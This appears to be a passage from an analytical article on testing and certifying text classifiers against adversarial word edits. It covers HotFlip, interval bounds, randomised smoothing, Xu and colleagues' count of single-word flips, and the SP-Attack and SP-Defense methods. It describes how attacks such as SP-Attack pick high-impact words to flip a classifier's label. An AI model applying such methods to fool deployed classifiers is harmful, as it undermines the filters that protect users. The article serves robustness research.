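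| Texts and edits | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under HotFlip | Under every candidate | Vulnerable texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, typos | Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 38% |
| Film reviews, typos | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 92% |
| Film reviews, synonyms | Normal | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 10% |
| Film reviews, synonyms | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 21% |
| News stories, typos | Normal | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 | 42% |
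| News stories, typos | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 | 44% |

More than half of all the film-review sentences have a combination of typos that flips the adversarially trained classifier's label. HotFlip finds such a combination for only about one in thirteen of these sentences. It therefore lowers the classifier's accuracy by only four points, which makes the classifier look much more robust than it is.

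With synonyms the gap is only 2.2 points, partly because the candidate sets are smaller. A search among a few thousand versions is less likely to miss the harmful ones than a search among a million. Huang and colleagues also found that the gap widened with the size of the set when they compared typos and synonyms on the film reviews.

The number of possible typos can't fully explain the gap between accuracy under HotFlip and oracle accuracy. The normally and adversarially trained classifiers faced the same typos, but the gap was 26 points for the first and 49 for the second. Adversarial training raised accuracy under HotFlip by 38 points but oracle accuracy by only 16, because the classifier had mostly learned to withstand the typos that HotFlip tends to pick. Many other typos still fooled it. A developer who trains and tests with the same attack can therefore greatly overestimate a classifier's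 robustness.

Neither explanation fully fits the results for news stories. Their candidate sets are far larger than the synonym sets, yet the gap after adversarial training is 3.9 points. Two typos probably matter less in a long story than three in a short sentence, so there were fewer vulnerable texts to miss. HotFlip still missed 44% of the vulnerable stories, about the same share as with normal training.

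HotFlip missed some very simple adversarial examples. Changing "seen" to "sern" in "you 've seen them a million times" switched the label from negative to positive, but HotFlip didn't find this change, although the sentence has only 26 versions with a single typo. It also missed that replacing "provides" with "gives" in "hollywood too rarely provides" switched the label from positive to negative.

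HotFlip was the weakest of the five attacks that Morris and colleagues compared. A better search might have missed far fewer sentences, so we can't use the 49-point gap as an estimate for attacks in general.

The classifiers were also shallow convolutional networks with a few additional layers. They are enough to show that testing with an attack can indicate robustness that is mostly absent, but the gap between measured and actual robustness could be smaller or larger in a large language model. Exhaustive checking works on a model of any size because it needs only the labels, though each of the million or so queries takes more compute on a larger model.

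Exhaustive checks don't remove false alarms either. One of the flips the exhaustive check found came from replacing "fails loudly" with "fails aloud", which is hardly natural English.

### Interval bound propagation

A certificate is a proof that no candidate in a stated set can change a text's label. It can cover far more candidates than anyone could try one by one. Huang and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which computes the range of values that each part of the network could take across the whole set.

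A made-up classifier with two words shows the steps. Each word enters the network as a single number. The first word is 2 and its substitutes are 1 and 3. The second word is 1 and its only substitute is 0. The network computes two intermediate values,

h₁ = max(0, w₁ − w₂)

h₂ = max(0, w₁ + w₂ − 1)

and then a margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one:

margin = h₂ − h₁ + 4

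The label is correct as long as the margin is positive.

1. Replace each word with the range of its options. The first word lies between 1 and 3, and the second between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the range of each intermediate value. The lowest h₁ is 1 − 1 = 0 and the highest is 3 − 0 = 3. The lowest h₂ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and the highest is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3.
3. Combine the worst ends of these ranges. The margin can't fall below 0 − 3 + 4 = 1.

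Since 1 is positive, no combination of substitutes can change the label. The calculation did not check each combination, and for a real text it would take about as long with 10³¹ candidates as with six.

The bound can also be too pessimistic. If the constant in the margin were 2 instead of 4, the calculation would give a lower bound of −1 and no certificate. Trying all six combinations shows that the margin never falls below 1. The bound of −1 comes from pairing h₂ = 0 with h₁ = 3, which would require the first word to be both 1 and 3. A missing certificate is therefore not evidence that a text is vulnerable.

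These impossible pairings add up from layer to layer, so the ranges usually become too wide to be useful unless the developer trains the classifier to keep them narrow. Huang and colleagues did this by adding the worst-case bound to the quantity that training minimises. On film reviews with typos, the resulting classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 74.2%, about five points below the adversarially trained one, but its oracle accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 25.8% for the adversarially trained one. Its accuracy under HotFlip matched its oracle accuracy to one decimal place.

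### The gap between attack and certificate

When a set is too large to check exhaustively, an attack and a certificate can still give upper and lower bounds on oracle accuracy. Suppose 80% of texts keep their correct label under an attack, and a certificate covers 60%. Oracle accuracy must then lie between 60% and 80%, because at least 60% of texts are proven safe and at least 20% are known to fail. Each text in the remaining 20% either has an adversarial example that the attack missed or is safe but the proof was too loose to show it.

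The reasoning requires the attack and the certificate to cover the same classifier, texts and candidates. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) met these conditions for full-length IMDB film reviews, in which every word could be replaced with a similar one. The median review had 10³¹ candidates, and the review with the most had 10²⁷¹.

Jia and colleagues first had to change the rules of Alzantot's genetic attack, which determines a word's allowed substitutes from the current version of the text. Under those rules, one replacement can allow or rule out another, and repeated replacements can take a word further from the original. They instead determined each word's substitutes from the original text, because their proof needed a fixed set of substitutes.

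The table gives results for a convolutional classifier on 1,000 reviews. Data augmentation adds randomly changed versions of each text to the training data. Robust training minimises the worst-case bound, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

| Training | Correct under the genetic attack | Certified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% | 7.8% |
| Data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% | 34.9% |
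| Robust | 75.0% | 74.2% | 0.8% |

With robust training, the attack can have missed at most 0.8% of the reviews, which is a strong result given the size of the candidate sets. The certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds to compute, while the attack took over three hours. However, the classifier's ordinary accuracy was 81%, compared with 89% after normal training.

With data augmentation, the attack may have missed flips in anywhere from almost none to more than a third of all reviews. Jia and colleagues mention that the gap between accuracy under attack and the share of reviews certified could come from missed flips or from loose bounds. Interval bounds are known to be loose for classifiers that haven't been trained for them, so they probably explain at least part of the gap. The uncertainty was even greater on sentence pairs from SNLI, where a classifier with an attention layer and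 data augmentation was correct on 70.8% of pairs under the attack, but the certificates covered only 1.4%.

The gap is small for the normally trained classifier because the attack flipped its predictions on so many reviews that few were left in doubt, not because the classifier is any safer.

A simpler way to guarantee robustness would be to make the classifier treat all similar words as the same word. Jia and colleagues found that chains of near-synonyms link words with opposite meanings. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 would have been in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

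Interval bounds have been much less useful for larger models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that the method gave no usable result on BERT, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Work on such bounds still used small networks in 2026. *S-GBT* (2026) proposes a new certificate for word substitutions and tests it on an LSTM and a convolutional classifier.

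### Randomised smoothing

For larger models, researchers mostly use randomised smoothing, which treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of a text, hides or deletes random words in each, runs the classifier on every copy and outputs the label with the most votes. An adversary who changes a few words can affect only the copies in which at least one of those words is still visible.

Take a text of 20 words, and let each copy show two random words and hide the other 18. If the adversary changes three words, the chance that a copy shows none of them is

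(17 × 16)/(20 × 19) ≈ 72%

The changes don't affect these copies, so the classifier gives them the same labels. At most 28% of the votes can change. If at least 85% of the copies originally voted "positive", at least 57% still do, and "positive" wins. With four changed words, up to 37% of the votes could change, which might leave "positive" with only 48%. The certificate for this text therefore covers any three replaced words but not four, so the text's "certified radius" is three.

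In general, if each copy shows s of the text's n words and the adversary changes d of them, the share of votes that can change is at most

1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n.

A long text has too many possible copies to run the classifier on them all, so the tester estimates the vote from a random sample and uses a cautious lower limit for the winning label's share. The certificate then holds with a stated confidence, often 95%. An adversary can't exploit the sampling, because it controls only the text and not which copies the tester draws.

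The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a bank that certifies the vote but runs its original classifier once per message has no guarantee for the labels it uses. Running the vote on every message takes a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual requirement at tens to hundreds of thousands of random samples per input, which is impractical for large models. Smoothing can also reduce ordinary accuracy. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) found that SAFER, which smooths with random synonyms, gained some robustness at the expense of accuracy, which fell from 96% to 82%.

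In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) applied smoothing to RoBERTa. Their method deletes words at random, removing a larger share from longer texts. The certificate covers inserted and deleted words as well as replacements. They used 1,000 randomly shortened copies of each text to predict its label and another 4,000 to certify it.

On IMDB reviews, deleting at least half of the words gave 94.6% accuracy and an average certified radius of 0.34 words. Deleting at least 90% raised the radius to 2.86 words but lowered accuracy to 88.0%. The average review has 231 words, so even the larger radius covers edits to only about one word in 80.

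In a separate test on 200 reviews, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of the smoothed classifier from 86.0% to 48.5%. Unlike Jia and colleagues' results, this figure and the certificates don't give upper and lower bounds on the same robust accuracy, because TextFooler could change more words than the certificates covered. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues also limited each attack to 3,000 queries and two hours, and counted a text as robust if the time ran out, so the attacks might have found more flips with more time.

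*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certified GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, using only queries to it. The average certified radius was 1.58 words on short film-review sentences and 3.51 on news stories. The method first uses a language model to reduce the text to its most informative words, and the certificate applies to this shortened version. It may not cover an edit to the full text that changes which words are kept.

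The proof also has a weak point, because it assumes that two texts produce identical copies whenever the random mask hides every word in which they differ. Wang and colleagues fill the hidden positions with substitutes for the original words, and different words will often have different substitutes. The formula also multiplies the share of votes that can change by a stability factor between 0 and 1. A lower factor gives a larger radius, so the reliability of the certificates depends on the value chosen for the factor.

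Wang and colleagues ran their attacks on the open-source model Vicuna. With their defence in place, DeepWordBug succeeded on 31.2% of the film-review sentences and 26.9% of the news stories. Since the certificates are for GPT-3.5, subtracting one set of results from the other would not give the share of missed examples for either model. These two studies of larger models therefore can't be combined to produce brackets like the narrow ones from 2019.

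### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the set of changes it was computed for. The certificates of Jia and colleagues cover replacing single words with listed substitutes, so a typo, an extra word, a rephrased sentence or an unlisted synonym can still change the label of a certified review. In the typo experiment by Huang and colleagues, the set contains "sern" as a misspelling of "seen" but not "sedn", although D, like R, is next to E on the keyboard.

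The set of texts covered can also be too broad. A smoothing certificate with a radius of one covers every possible replacement of one word, including "good" with "terrible". In a short review, that replacement may change the correct label, and the certificate then guarantees that the classifier will keep its original label, which is now wrong. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edited words is only a proxy for similarity of meaning.

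### Random sampling and the 3/n bound

A tester who can neither check every text nor prove anything about the classifier can still draw a random sample. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound, the tester looks for the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

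Suppose a bank draws 1,000 messages at random from its chatbot's traffic, has people check the labels and finds no errors. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is then about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the chatbot sends a million messages a day, that bound allows up to about 3,000 errors a day. To lower the bound to one error a day, the bank would need to check about three million messages and find no errors.

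The bound applies only to the kind of messages the bank sampled. If the bank changes the chatbot or customers start asking about a new product, the error rate may rise, and the old bound no longer applies. The bound also requires the messages to be sampled independently. A thousand near-copies of one reply would provide much less evidence than a thousand independent messages.

Random draws from a candidate set have the same limitation. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 times at random from the 2,951 versions of "you 've seen them a million times" and no draw flips the label. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of the versions, or about nine, could still flip it. If exactly one version flips the label, the tester has a 71% chance of never drawing it.

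This matters little if typos occur at random, because a customer would rarely type the one harmful version. But an adversary chooses versions deliberately and needs only one that works. *ProCerDCL* (2026) compares the two situations on BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Its probabilistic certificates apply to random replacements, in which each word has a fixed chance of being swapped for one of its ten nearest neighbours in the word embedding. A greedy attack using the same set of replacements changed the classifier's label for 64% to 100% of texts, depending on the setting.

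The bank's figure of 3,000 errors a day therefore doesn't limit how many errors someone can cause by choosing the inputs. An adversary who finds one message that the classifier mislabels can send it repeatedly, and the classifier will mislabel it every time.

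## A count of every single-word substitution

Xu and colleagues counted every single-word substitution that changed a BERT classifier's prediction on a sample of sentences. They tried each of about 20,000 words at every position.

### One-word flips in the outputs of other attacks

The idea came from the outputs of existing attacks. Xu and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers on two datasets: AG News, which sorts stories into four topics, and a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative. They used TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, an attack that can insert and merge words as well as replace them. All three attacks may change several words, but many of their successful outputs had only one changed word:

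| Attack | News stories | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.0% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 35.8% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 38.6% | 66.2% |

Veeramachaneni told Chandler that "most of the time" the adversarial sentences differed from the originals by one word. That is true of BAE and CLARE on film reviews, but on news stories most of the flips from all three attacks needed more than one change.

The same words also changed the classifier's label in different sentences. Inserting "online" into business stories, for example, repeatedly made the classifier label them as technology news.

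An attack based on synonyms would rarely propose "online". For example, a business story might contain the sentence "The retailer reported higher quarterly sales." TextFooler wouldn't replace "quarterly" with "online", because they aren't synonyms. It would consider "online" only if the story already contained a word like "internet". But a story about a retailer's higher online sales is still business news, so the classifier is wrong if it labels the story as technology after the substitution.

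However, the replacement changes the meaning of the sentence. TextFooler's failure to find this flip is therefore a miss only for a tester who accepts any replacement that leaves the correct label unchanged, even if the meaning is different.

Before this study, Lei Xu proposed replacing a single word with one especially likely to cause errors, in his February 2023 PhD thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*. Xu and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in January 2024, and the journal *Expert Systems* published it in July 2025. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had designed an attack around single-word changes before.

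This overlooks at least one earlier search. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) looked for single-word substitutions that changed the classification of 100 IMDB film reviews. It found one for about 6% of the words with one word embedding and about 40% with another. That search checked whether each word in a text had a harmful replacement, whereas Xu and colleagues start from a replacement and count how many sentences it can flip.

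### Flip capability and single-word robustness

The results of every single-word substitution can be recorded in a grid with one row for each sentence that the classifier labels correctly and one column for each word in the vocabulary. For each cell, the column's word replaces each word in the row's sentence, one at a time. The cell gets a 1 if at least one of these substitutions flips the label and a 0 otherwise.

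The flip capability of a word w, written κ(w), is the share of sentences that the word can flip:

κ(w) = number of 1s in the word's column ÷ number of sentences

Single-word robustness, written ρ, is the share of sentence-and-word pairs in which the word can't flip the sentence from any position:

ρ = number of 0s in the grid ÷ number of cells

All the columns have the same height, so the average of κ over all words equals the share of 1s in the whole grid. The remaining cells are 0s, which gives

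ρ = 1 − average κ

The attack success rate doesn't show how many of the substitutions in the grid flip the classifier. In a made-up example with two sentences and ten words, the grid has 20 cells. The table compares a classifier that any one of eight words can flip on each sentence with a classifier that only one word can flip.

| | One flipping word per sentence | Eight flipping words per sentence |
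|---|---|---|
| Cells with a 1 | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average κ | 10% | 80% |
| ρ | 90% | 20% |
| Success rate of an attack that finds every vulnerable sentence | 100% | 100% |

The success rate is the same for both classifiers, but an adversary who picks a word at random is much more likely to succeed against the second.

ρ hides something too. If both 1s in the first grid belonged to the same sentence, ρ would still be 90%, but the other sentence would be safe and the success rate would be 50%. A tester who wants to know how many sentences are vulnerable still needs the success rate.

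Xu and colleagues' results show this difference in real data. Their own one-word attack succeeded against BERT on 82.7% of news stories and 82.1% of sentences from SST2, a second film-review dataset. The estimated ρ was 91.5% for the news stories and 74.7% for SST2. The share of pairs that flipped was therefore about three times as high in SST2 (25.3%) as in the news stories (8.5%), although the attack's success rates were almost equal. SST2 sentences average 20 words, compared with 43 for the news stories, so each word probably affects the classification more.

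Ordinary accuracy isn't a good guide to ρ either. BERT was 94.5% accurate on a hate-speech dataset, slightly better than on the news stories, but its estimated ρ was only 72.6%.

### The brute-force count

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. Xu and colleagues excluded punctuation and word fragments, leaving about 20,000 words. A news story of average length has 43 words, so filling one row of the grid takes about 43 × 20,000 = 860,000 queries.

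The count covered BERT on AG News and on the film reviews. On one Nvidia V100, a graphics processor common in machine learning, a news story took 720 seconds and a film review took 415. The whole count took 197 hours for the news stories and 115 hours for the film reviews, which implies roughly 1,000 texts from each dataset.

The exact ρ was 90.9% for the news stories and 83.8% for the film reviews, so the average word could flip 9.1% of the stories and 16.2% of the reviews. The same figures mean that about 1,800 words could flip the average story and about 3,200 could flip the average review.

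Xu and colleagues found that 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of the stories and 12.4% of the reviews. The top 0.1% of words, about 20 of them, could flip "as much as" 38.7% of the stories and 49.4% of the reviews. Despite the phrase "as much as", 38.7% is more likely to be the group's minimum or average than its maximum, because "Linux" alone has a κ of 49% on news stories.

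The 49.4% figure for film reviews is a share of the sentences, but Chandler's article treats it as a share of the flips, stating that 0.1% of the vocabulary could account for almost half of all reversals. Even if each of the top 0.1% of words could flip every sentence, these words would account for only 0.1% ÷ 9.1%, or 1.1%, of the flipping pairs on news stories, and 0.6% on film reviews. Their real share must be smaller. A test limited to these words may reveal many vulnerable sentences, but it leaves out about 99% of the pairs that flip.

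Seven of the ten words with the highest κ on news stories relate to technology. Xu and colleagues argue that one occurrence of "Linux" can't turn a sports or business story into technology news, so the classifier has probably learned a superficial link between the word and the label. Nouns make up 899 of the top 1,000 words on news stories, but only 516 on film reviews, where 330 are verbs.

The flips on film reviews are harder to interpret because the top ten words there are mostly negative, such as "never". Replacing "always" with "never" in "always funny" should change the classifier's label. The grid still records a 1, because κ and ρ count every change of label, regardless of meaning or fluency.

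Xu and colleagues tested how much the classifier needs these words by deleting each one from training sentences that contained it. Accuracy had been close to 100%. After the deletions, it stayed above 70% on film reviews for eight of the ten words, so many reviews contain enough other evidence for the classifier to get the label right. They count every changed label as an error, even though deleting "never" from "never funny" also changes the correct label, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the flips in the grid are real errors.

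### Estimating the count with gradients

A developer would have to repeat the brute-force count for every new dataset and every new version of the classifier. Xu and colleagues therefore designed a faster method that uses gradients to choose which substitutions to test. For each sentence, it works as follows.

1. Replace the word at one position with a mask, a placeholder that BERT uses for a missing word. Run the classifier and compute the gradient at the mask. Repeat this for every position.
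2. Use the gradients to estimate, for every word at every position, the probability that the classifier would give to the correct label.
3. Sort the substitutions from the lowest estimated probability to the highest and run the classifier on them in that order. Once a word has flipped the sentence, skip its other positions. Stop after m failures in a row.
4. Sort the words by how many earlier sentences with the same label they have flipped. Try each word that hasn't yet flipped this sentence, but only at the position with the lowest estimate. Stop again after m failures in a row.

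The default for m is 512. Step 3 is the method's first phase and step 4 its second.

The estimate in step 2 uses the logarithm of the probability:

estimated log-probability = log-probability with the mask + gradient · (word's numbers − mask's numbers)

The dot means multiplying each number in the gradient by the matching number in the difference and adding up the products. Suppose each word is represented by only two numbers, the mask is (0, 0), the gradient is (−1.2, 0.4) and the log-probability with the mask is −0.1, a probability of 90%. For a word with the numbers (1, 0.5), the estimate is −0.1 − 1.2 + 0.2 = −1.1, or about 33%. For a word with (0.2, 0.6), the two products cancel out and the estimate stays at 90%, so the method tests the first word much earlier.

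This method needs a separate backward pass for every position because it takes the gradient with that position's word masked, whereas HotFlip takes it at the original word. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods and found that masking came closer to the brute-force result in the same amount of time.

The second phase gives the method another chance to find flips that the gradient ranks too low. If "Linux" has flipped many business stories, it is worth trying on the next one regardless of its gradient ranking. This helps little with the first few sentences, when the method has hardly any record of which words work.

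On film reviews, the method used an average of 12,242 queries per sentence, about 2% of the roughly 640,000 that brute force needs. It counts a flip only after confirming it with the classifier, so it never overcounts. But it can stop early and miss some flips, so its κ is a lower bound and its ρ an upper bound. With no limit on failures, it would give the exact values.

Xu and colleagues describe the loss from stopping early as small, and their figures allow a rough check. For BERT, the estimated ρ is 91.5% on news stories and 86.4% on film reviews, while the exact values are 90.9% and 83.8%. The estimates come from 1,000 training sentences per dataset. The brute-force running times imply that the exact values also come from about 1,000 sentences, but Xu and colleagues don't state that the samples were the same.

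If the samples were the same, the estimate found 8.5 of every 9.1 flips on news stories and 13.6 of every 16.2 on film reviews. It missed about 7% of the flipping pairs on news stories and 16% on film reviews. If the samples differed, chance could explain part of the gap. Missing 16% of the pairs matters little for finding the most harmful words, but a developer who reads the estimated ρ as a measurement would think the classifier is more robust than it is.

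### SP-Attack

Xu and colleagues used the estimated κ to build SP-Attack, which changes only one word per sentence. It takes the 50 words with the highest κ and considers each of them at every position. For a film review of 32 words, this gives a pool of 32 × 50 = 1,600 candidates. SP-Attack runs the classifier on candidates drawn from the pool until it has found 50 flips or the pool is empty. Then it gives each flip the score

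3 × similarity − 20 × (perplexity of the new sentence ÷ perplexity of the original)

and returns the one with the highest score. The similarity comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder. Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model, here BERT, finds a sentence, so awkward sentences have a high perplexity. The weights favour fluency heavily: a rise of only 1.5% in perplexity cancels out a gain of 0.1 in similarity.

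The published experiments used the sentence encoder to compare meanings for all attacks, instead of the large language model that Veeramachaneni describes. A flip counted as a success only if the altered text's similarity to the original was above 0.8. People then rated a sample.

The table gives success rates against BERT in per cent. The "one word" columns include only flips in which the attack changed a single word.

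| Attack | News, any number of words | News, one word | Film reviews, any number of words | Film reviews, one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2 | 11.1 | 72.4 | 35.6 |
| BAE | 19.3 | 6.9 | 41.3 | 27.5 |
| CLARE | 84.4 | 32.6 | 90.0 | 59.6 |
| SP-Attack | 82.7 | 82.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |

By changing one word, SP-Attack did about as well as CLARE did by changing several. Once the word list was ready, SP-Attack also needed only 470 queries per film review, compared with 1,460 for CLARE.

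Building the word list also takes queries, however. Estimating κ from 1,000 film reviews at 12,242 queries each takes about 12.2 million queries. SP-Attack uses 990 fewer queries per review than CLARE, so it would have to attack more than 12,000 reviews before its total was lower. In the experiments, it attacked 1,000 sentences per dataset. The lower query count per review is more useful to an adversary who gets the list from somebody else. Xu and colleagues give the example of an insider who computes the list and leaks the most harmful words.

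Two people rated each attack's changed versions of 100 texts from each dataset, chosen from those that TextFooler, CLARE and SP-Attack had all flipped. The average ratings for similarity and fluency, on a scale of 1 to 5, never differed by more than 0.1 between the attacks. The differences were larger when the raters judged whether the original label still applied. On news stories, they said it did in 87% of judgements for SP-Attack, 82% for CLARE and 80% for TextFooler. On film reviews, the figures were 93%, 83% and 69%.

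With so few texts, the five-point lead over CLARE on news stories could be due to chance. The ten-point lead on film reviews is harder to attribute to chance, and it is consistent with the smaller edit, since changing only one word gives an attack fewer opportunities to change the label.

Multiplying the success rates by these percentages gives a rough estimate of the share of texts each attack flips validly. On film reviews, SP-Attack's 93.5% becomes 87%, CLARE's 90.0% becomes 75% and TextFooler's 72.4% becomes 50%. On news stories, SP-Attack and CLARE fall to 72% and 69%. These estimates assume that the raters would have judged the other flips the same way. They may be too high, because the sample contains only texts that all three attacks could flip, which were probably the easiest ones.

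### SP-Defense

The same kind of search can produce training data. SP-Defense trains the classifier further on changed sentences with their original labels. In half of every training batch, it makes the one replacement that is most likely to cause an error, based on the gradient. For the other half, it chooses at random among the unchanged sentence, a random replacement and a replacement typical of another label, such as a sports word in a business story.

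Xu and colleagues compared SP-Defense with two other training methods, one that adds only random replacements and one that uses examples from the gradient-based attack A2T. The table gives SP-Attack's success rate against BERT as a percentage.

| Dataset | No defence | Random replacements | A2T | SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.7 | 66.2 | 62.7 | 33.7 |
| Film reviews | 93.5 | 84.2 | 69.3 | 61.8 |
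| SST2 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
| Hate speech | 92.1 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 64.4 |

Chandler reports the fall from 66% to 33.7% as a comparison with "competing methods of testing classifier outputs". Both figures come from the AG News row and from the same test, SP-Attack. The classifier at 66.2% was trained with random replacements, and the one at 33.7% was trained with SP-Defense. So the difference shows that SP-Defense protected this classifier better than random replacements did, but it doesn't measure whether older tests miss adversarial examples.

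SP-Defense changed ordinary accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points in these four cases, and accuracy rose slightly on AG News. It was also faster than A2T, taking 1.4 hours on AG News instead of 15.

The gain in robustness was far smaller on new texts than on the training data. On film reviews, SP-Defense raised BERT's estimated ρ from 86.4% to 99.8% for training sentences, which suggests that almost no one-word flips remained. For test sentences, ρ rose only from 77.2% to 83.1%. The share of flipping pairs fell by almost 99% on the training sentences but by only about a quarter on the test sentences. A developer who measured ρ on the training set alone would greatly overestimate how well the defence works on new texts.

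These values of ρ also come from the gradient-based estimate, and SP-Defense trains the classifier to withstand replacements chosen using gradients. The estimate may therefore miss more flips on the defended classifier than on the original. A similar problem arose with HotFlip in experiments by Huang and colleagues, where the classifier had mostly learned to withstand the replacements HotFlip selects. Xu and colleagues ran the brute-force count only on undefended BERT, so the size of this effect is unknown.

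Other attacks still worked well after the extra training. On AG News, TextFooler's success rate fell from 65.2% to 60.9% and CLARE's from 84.4% to 81.4%. CLARE succeeded on at least 75% of the texts for both BERT and DistilBERT on all four datasets. SP-Defense reduced CLARE's one-word flips, from 32.6% to 19.0% of texts on AG News, but CLARE could usually flip the label by changing more words.

SP-Defense can also train the classifier on wrong labels, because it doesn't check whether a replacement changes the correct label. If the gradient leads it to replace "wonderful" with "terrible" in a short positive review, the classifier learns to call the new version positive. Accuracy stayed stable, so this probably did little harm on ordinary reviews, but an ordinary test set contains few pairs of sentences that differ in one decisive word.

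### How much older attacks miss

TextFooler and BAE fail to flip many vulnerable sentences. On film reviews, SP-Attack succeeded on 93.5% of the texts and TextFooler on 72.4%, so at least 21% of the texts have a flip that SP-Attack found and TextFooler didn't. For BAE, the figure is at least 52%.

The comparison with CLARE is much closer. CLARE did slightly better than SP-Attack against BERT on AG News, and it had the higher success rate in seven of the 12 combinations of classifier (BERT, DistilBERT or RoBERTa) and dataset. On film reviews with DistilBERT, CLARE succeeded on 89.8% of texts and SP-Attack on 73.2%, so SP-Attack missed possible attacks on at least 16% of the texts. These results don't support a general claim that older methods overlook vulnerable sentences that the new one finds.

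SP-Attack also had the advantage of using the classifier's gradients, which it needs to estimate κ, while TextFooler, BAE and CLARE use only the classifier's outputs. SP-Attack's later queries need no gradients, but they rely on a list of words already known to work on that classifier. Its candidates also differ, because it can replace almost any word with "Linux" if the sentence encoder accepts the result. The gap between SP-Attack and TextFooler shows that TextFooler's synonyms leave out many words that fool the classifier, but it doesn't measure how well TextFooler searches the synonyms it has.

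The one-word columns exaggerate the gap further, because they appear to count the one-word flips from attacks that could change as many words as usual. Xu and colleagues say in an appendix that the attacks were forced to change only one word, but each figure equals the attack's ordinary success rate multiplied by the share of its flips with one changed word. For TextFooler on AG News, 65.2% × 17.0% = 11.1%.

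This test is harder for TextFooler than a real one-word attack would be. Because TextFooler keeps its earlier replacements, it usually reports two changed words even when the second alone would have flipped the label. A version that restored the first word before trying the second would have found the one-word flip.

Veeramachaneni's remark that existing methods miss many examples is easier to defend if it refers to individual flips. About 3,200 words can each flip the label of the average film review when substituted for one of its words, while TextFooler and SP-Attack each return at most one changed text per review.

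Some of the 3,200 words don't produce valid adversarial examples, though, because they make the sentence ungrammatical or change the correct label, as "never" can in a positive review. Xu and colleagues had people rate the fluency and similarity of only the outputs that SP-Attack had selected from its flips. A random sample from the full grid would probably contain many more invalid flips. Without ratings for such a sample, there is no way to tell how many of the 3,200 a test should have caught.

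All the counts also come from small models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa). The title of the journal version mentions large language models, but Xu and colleagues leave the effect of single-word changes on those models to future work.

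## Experiments that vary the kind of edit

The count by Xu and colleagues covers every one-word replacement, but replacing a word can't add another or reorder the sentence. An attack can find only the adversarial examples that its transformation can produce, even with a better search algorithm.

### What each transformation leaves out

| Kind of edit | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
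| Character edits | "network" → "netw0rk" | New wordings without spelling mistakes |
| Synonyms from a dictionary or word embedding | "totally" → "fully" | Words missing from the list, added words, new word order |
| Replacement by a language model | "cybersecurity" → "encryption" | Added words, new word order |
| Insertion and merging | "I recommend" → "I highly recommend" | Most changes of word order |
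| Controlled paraphrase | A sentence recast to fit a given structure | Structures that the tester didn't supply, misspellings |
| Whole-sentence rewriting | Passive voice → active voice | Wordings that the rewriting model rarely produces |

The "cybersecurity" example comes from the CLARE paper, *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). TextFooler can't replace this word because its synonym table doesn't contain it. CLARE hides the word and uses a masked language model, which is trained to fill in missing words, to find replacements that fit. It can also insert a word after "cybersecurity" or merge "cybersecurity chief" into "chief".

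A replacement word can fit a sentence but change the sentence's meaning. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "the food was good", where the language model may suggest "bad" for the last word, and uses a sentence-similarity filter to remove such suggestions. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead leaves the original word visible while the model suggests replacements, because if the model can't see "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. For sentiment classifiers, it also filters out known antonyms, but the paper acknowledges that some still get through.

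### From passive to active voice

Lei Xu and Kalyan Veeramachaneni studied whole-sentence rewriting before they counted single-word substitutions. *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling* (Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni, 2020) gives the example of a news headline labelled "World", "Turkey is put on track for EU membership". Their program, RewritingSampler, changed it to "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership", and the classifier labelled the new version "Business". The rewrite adds "full" and makes the EU the subject, but the story is still world news.

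Both sentences have eight words and differ at four positions. "Turkey" became "EU", "is" became "puts", "put" became "Turkey", and "EU" became "full". None of these pairs are synonyms, so TextFooler would not propose any of these changes.

CLARE doesn't need synonyms, but it computes each edit separately on the original sentence. For CLARE to put "Turkey" in the third position, its language model would have to assign the word a high probability in "Turkey is Turkey on track for EU membership". The sentence is fluent once all the edits are made, but not after any one of them alone.

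RewritingSampler gets there as follows.

1. Pick a random position in the sentence and hide the word there.
2. Have BERT compute a probability for every entry in its vocabulary.
3. Multiply each probability by a weight that depends on how similar the new sentence would be to the original.
4. Draw a word at random from the resulting distribution and put it in the sentence.
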